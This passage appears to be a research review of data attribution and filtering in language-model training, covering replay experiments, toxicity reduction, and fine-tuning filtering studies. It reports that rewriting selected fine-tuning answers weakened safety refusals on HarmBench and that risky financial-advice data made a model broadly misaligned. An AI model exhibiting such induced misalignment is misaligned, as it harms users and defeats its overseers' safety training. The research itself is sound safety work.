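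Their first study examined facts that the model had just learned, such as the capital of France. Replacing the documents that mentioned both terms in a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", affected 0.5% to 4.7% of all documents. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either term prevented the learning completely, but affected 17% to 44% of all documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the results. Moving relevant documents forward from the next stretch of training helped the model learn facts earlier.

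The second study tested gender bias with pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. The researchers swapped the pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, and the bias fell in both models. This edit changed less than 1% of the tokens and kept each document's topic, source and style, so it introduced far fewer confounds than removing the documents would have.

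The third study used exam questions, mostly on science. The researchers replaced the documents whose keywords or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) best matched each question. The table gives accuracy on questions that the original model had just learned to answer.

| Model and test | Same text replayed | Keyword matches replaced | Embedding matches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
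| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

The "same text" column is a control. The researchers chose only questions that the original checkpoint had answered correctly, but when they replayed identical text from an identical starting point, accuracy was only 78% to 90%. They attribute the variation between identical runs to noise from distributing the training across processors. Comparing the edited runs with the original checkpoint would have added 10 to 22 points to the apparent effect.

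Keyword matching had the larger effect in every row, but it also replaced 1.6 to 1.8 times as many tokens as embedding matching, so the amount of text replaced may explain part of the difference. The matches were also imprecise, as GPT-5 judged that only 10% to 61% of sampled matches, depending on the test and the method, contained enough information to answer the question. The replacements came from the least relevant documents available, so the edited text probably had less science of every kind. Replacing an equal amount of unrelated science text would show how much of the fall came from losing the specific information.

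### What a short replay leaves out

For the smaller model, 500 steps cover about a billion tokens. The starting checkpoint already contains everything the model learned from earlier text, which may be why removing the matching documents often suppressed only part of the learning. Repeating a replay also doesn't measure chance variation from that earlier training.

The replays covered early training, when the models were learning quickly, and the models were tested immediately afterwards. Later text might teach the missing facts anyway, or the model might forget what it had learned, as in Bordt and Pawelczyk's forgetting experiment. A replay therefore measures how documents affect the next checkpoint, which may differ from how they affect the finished model.

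To study refusals, a researcher could replay a late stretch of pretraining and then give the original and edited models the same post-training.

### Attribution as a guide for pretraining

Matlin and colleagues argue that developers should use attribution to discover which properties make data useful or harmful, and turn those properties into rules for selecting new data. Their position paper reports no new experiments. In their proposed procedure, a developer tracks safety and capability during training, traces a result to particular data, suggests an explanation and tests it with a limited change to the data. The developer revises the explanation if it fails the test, or can try the resulting rule on new text if it passes.

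Matlin and colleagues want each test's results for the target behaviour, related capabilities, safety and general language modelling reported together. The developer should set the acceptable losses in advance, and a gain on one measure can't make up for an unacceptable loss on another. A rule based on attribution should also beat selection methods that need less compute when both have the same total compute budget, including the compute used for attribution. The researchers accept that their position fails if such rules can't do this.

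The main example is the toxicity experiment in *IF-GUIDE*, whose first attempt failed. The researchers trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text, scored each document's influence on toxic output, removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained. Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but worsened perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 21%.

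They suspected that harmless tokens were distorting the scores, since high-scoring documents often contained a lot of punctuation and common words such as "the". They therefore subtracted each document's influence on non-toxic text and scored tokens individually. They then selected about 2% of the tokens and changed the training loss:

L = −Σ log p(other tokens) + λ Σ log p(selected tokens)

The researchers set λ to 1, which trains the model to give the selected tokens a low probability. With λ = 0, the model would not learn to predict those tokens, as in token-level filtering.

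Matlin and colleagues summarise the result as a 4- to 10-fold reduction in explicit and implicit toxicity, in models of up to a billion parameters. The range combines two measures, both based on 25 continuations of each prompt. The average score of each prompt's most toxic continuation fell by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, implicit toxicity, such as stereotyping, fell by smaller factors of 2.2 and 2.4.

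The result is also less impressive when capability is taken into account. Perplexity rose by 19% and 29% in the two one-billion-parameter models, a capability loss similar to the smaller model's when the researchers removed half of its documents. They consider these losses comparable to those from earlier methods and suggest that the larger models had too little training data.

Attribution may explain only part of the drop in toxicity, because the final method changed the scores, the unit of selection and the training loss. In the Pythia model, an ordinary toxicity filter lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 59% to 36%, and the full method lowered it to 6.5%. But the filter replaced whole documents, while the full method penalised tokens. Penalising an equal number of tokens chosen by a simple toxicity classifier would isolate the contribution of the influence scores.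 Matlin and colleagues agree that a comparison with token classifiers that need little compute is still needed.

### Removing attributed data from fine-tuning

In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) tested attribution on a wider range of behaviours. They studied supervised fine-tuning, a part of post-training, rather than pretraining. They fine-tuned the midtrained OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the original fine-tuning data. To save compute, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

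They studied seven behaviours: using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning politically liberal, giving answers friendly to the Chinese government, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while redirecting the user. They ranked the training examples for each behaviour with four kinds of method:

- influence scores calculated with EK-FAC
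- probes of the model's activations
- comparisons of how fine-tuning shifted the activations
- ratings by another language model

They then removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained, and compared the result with removing the same number at random. For most behaviours, targeted removal was no better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model use it less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data also didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text.

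Refusal was the main exception. Removing the attributed examples reduced it, and probes and language model ratings worked best for choosing which examples to remove. Fine-tuning only on coding problems didn't produce refusal, but adding the attributed examples to the coding problems did. Removing the examples chosen by one probe also seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the resulting model had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored like the midtrained model on the other behaviours too.

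A test with a known cause suggests most of the methods can work. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which can make a model broadly misaligned, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then used each method to remove 6,000 examples.

| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence scores | 4,249 | 12.2% |
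| Activation shifts | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model ratings | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Filtering by influence scores reduced misalignment little more than removing examples at random, even though it removed more of the risky examples than filtering by activation shifts did. Either it matters which examples remain, or results vary a lot between fine-tuning runs.

The weak results for the other behaviours may be partly due to how Rosser and Lee chose and measured them. The midtrained model gave usable assistant-like answers only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after their fine-tuning. Some of the apparent differences in behaviour therefore came from the fine-tuned model staying on task more often. Almost any conversation data could teach that, so removing examples of a particular behaviour wouldn't undo it. The language model that rated the examples may also have missed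 some direct examples of validating feelings, because its printed instructions were to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference.

### Rewriting instead of removing

In another fine-tuning experiment, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026, *From Reweighting to Rewriting*) used influence scores to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for four models. They mainly studied whether the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Keeping the prompts but rewriting the answers to encourage or discourage the behaviour changed it in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did.

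They found a similar pattern for safety refusals in a 7-billion-parameter model. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the safety score was 84.1% with the original data and 82.5% after they deleted the examples expected to support refusal most. Rewriting those same examples to discourage refusal lowered the score to 41.6%, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 63.1%. On a set of jailbreak prompts, rewriting random examples had almost as much effect as rewriting the selected ones.

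Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can identify good places to intervene even when deletion has little effect. Rewriting removes the original answers and adds new ones, so its effect doesn't show that the original answers caused the behaviour. The deletion results are more relevant to filtering, which only removes text.

### When either of two groups is enough

Removing documents that teach a behaviour can also have no effect, because other documents teach the same behaviour. Suppose that document groups A and B can each teach a model to validate users' feelings. The invented numbers below are the shares of replies that validate the user's feelings.

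| | Group B kept | Group B removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A kept** | 60% | 60% |
| **Group A removed** | 60% | 10% |

Removing either group A or group B alone changes nothing. Removing both lowers the rate from 60% to 10%, and the interaction between them accounts for the whole 50-point drop. A researcher who only removed each group separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Adding either group to data that contain neither would reveal its effect, because the rate would rise from 10% to 60%. Addition tests whether a group is sufficient to produce the effect, which removal cannot show because it only tests whether the group is necessary given the rest of the data.

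Redundancy also distorts influence scores. *Simfluence* (2023) notes that influence functions split credit among redundant examples. A hundred documents that teach something essential can therefore each rank below one document that teaches something minor but unique. Removing the top 10% of a ranking may miss the documents behind the behaviours that the data teach most often.

Adding up individual scores also leaves out interactions between examples. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of examples. On six combinations of dataset and model, its estimates matched the results of retraining without a group much better than simple sums did. The models were small classifiers, so it is unclear how well the method would predict the effect of removing many documents from a pretraining corpus.

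If the model learned the same behaviour in more than one training stage, that could explain much of what Rosser and Lee found. About 50 of their 25,000 examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", so a 10% cut, which removed 2,500 examples, could have removed them all if the ranking was good. If it did, the model must have had another source for the behaviour. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned many assistant-like behaviours in midtraining, which included conversation data related to the fine-tuning set, and that fine-tuning on almost any assistant data brings them out.

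To test this, they fine-tuned a checkpoint from before midtraining. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings at the 10% level. We would expect this if midtraining supplied the second group, although they also trained this model four times as long. Refusal also fits the explanation. Coding data didn't produce it, so the model had no obvious substitute for the removed examples.

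Researchers could look for redundancy in pretraining by replaying a stretch of text four times, once with document groups A and B, once with only A, once with only B, and once with neither. At the speed Bordt and Pawelczyk report for a model of about a billion parameters, 500 steps take about 15 GPU-hours, so five repeats of all four versions would take about 300. This test could still miss redundancy if the model had already learned the behaviour from text before the starting checkpoint. All four versions would then give the same result, even if A and B would each have been enough to teach it.
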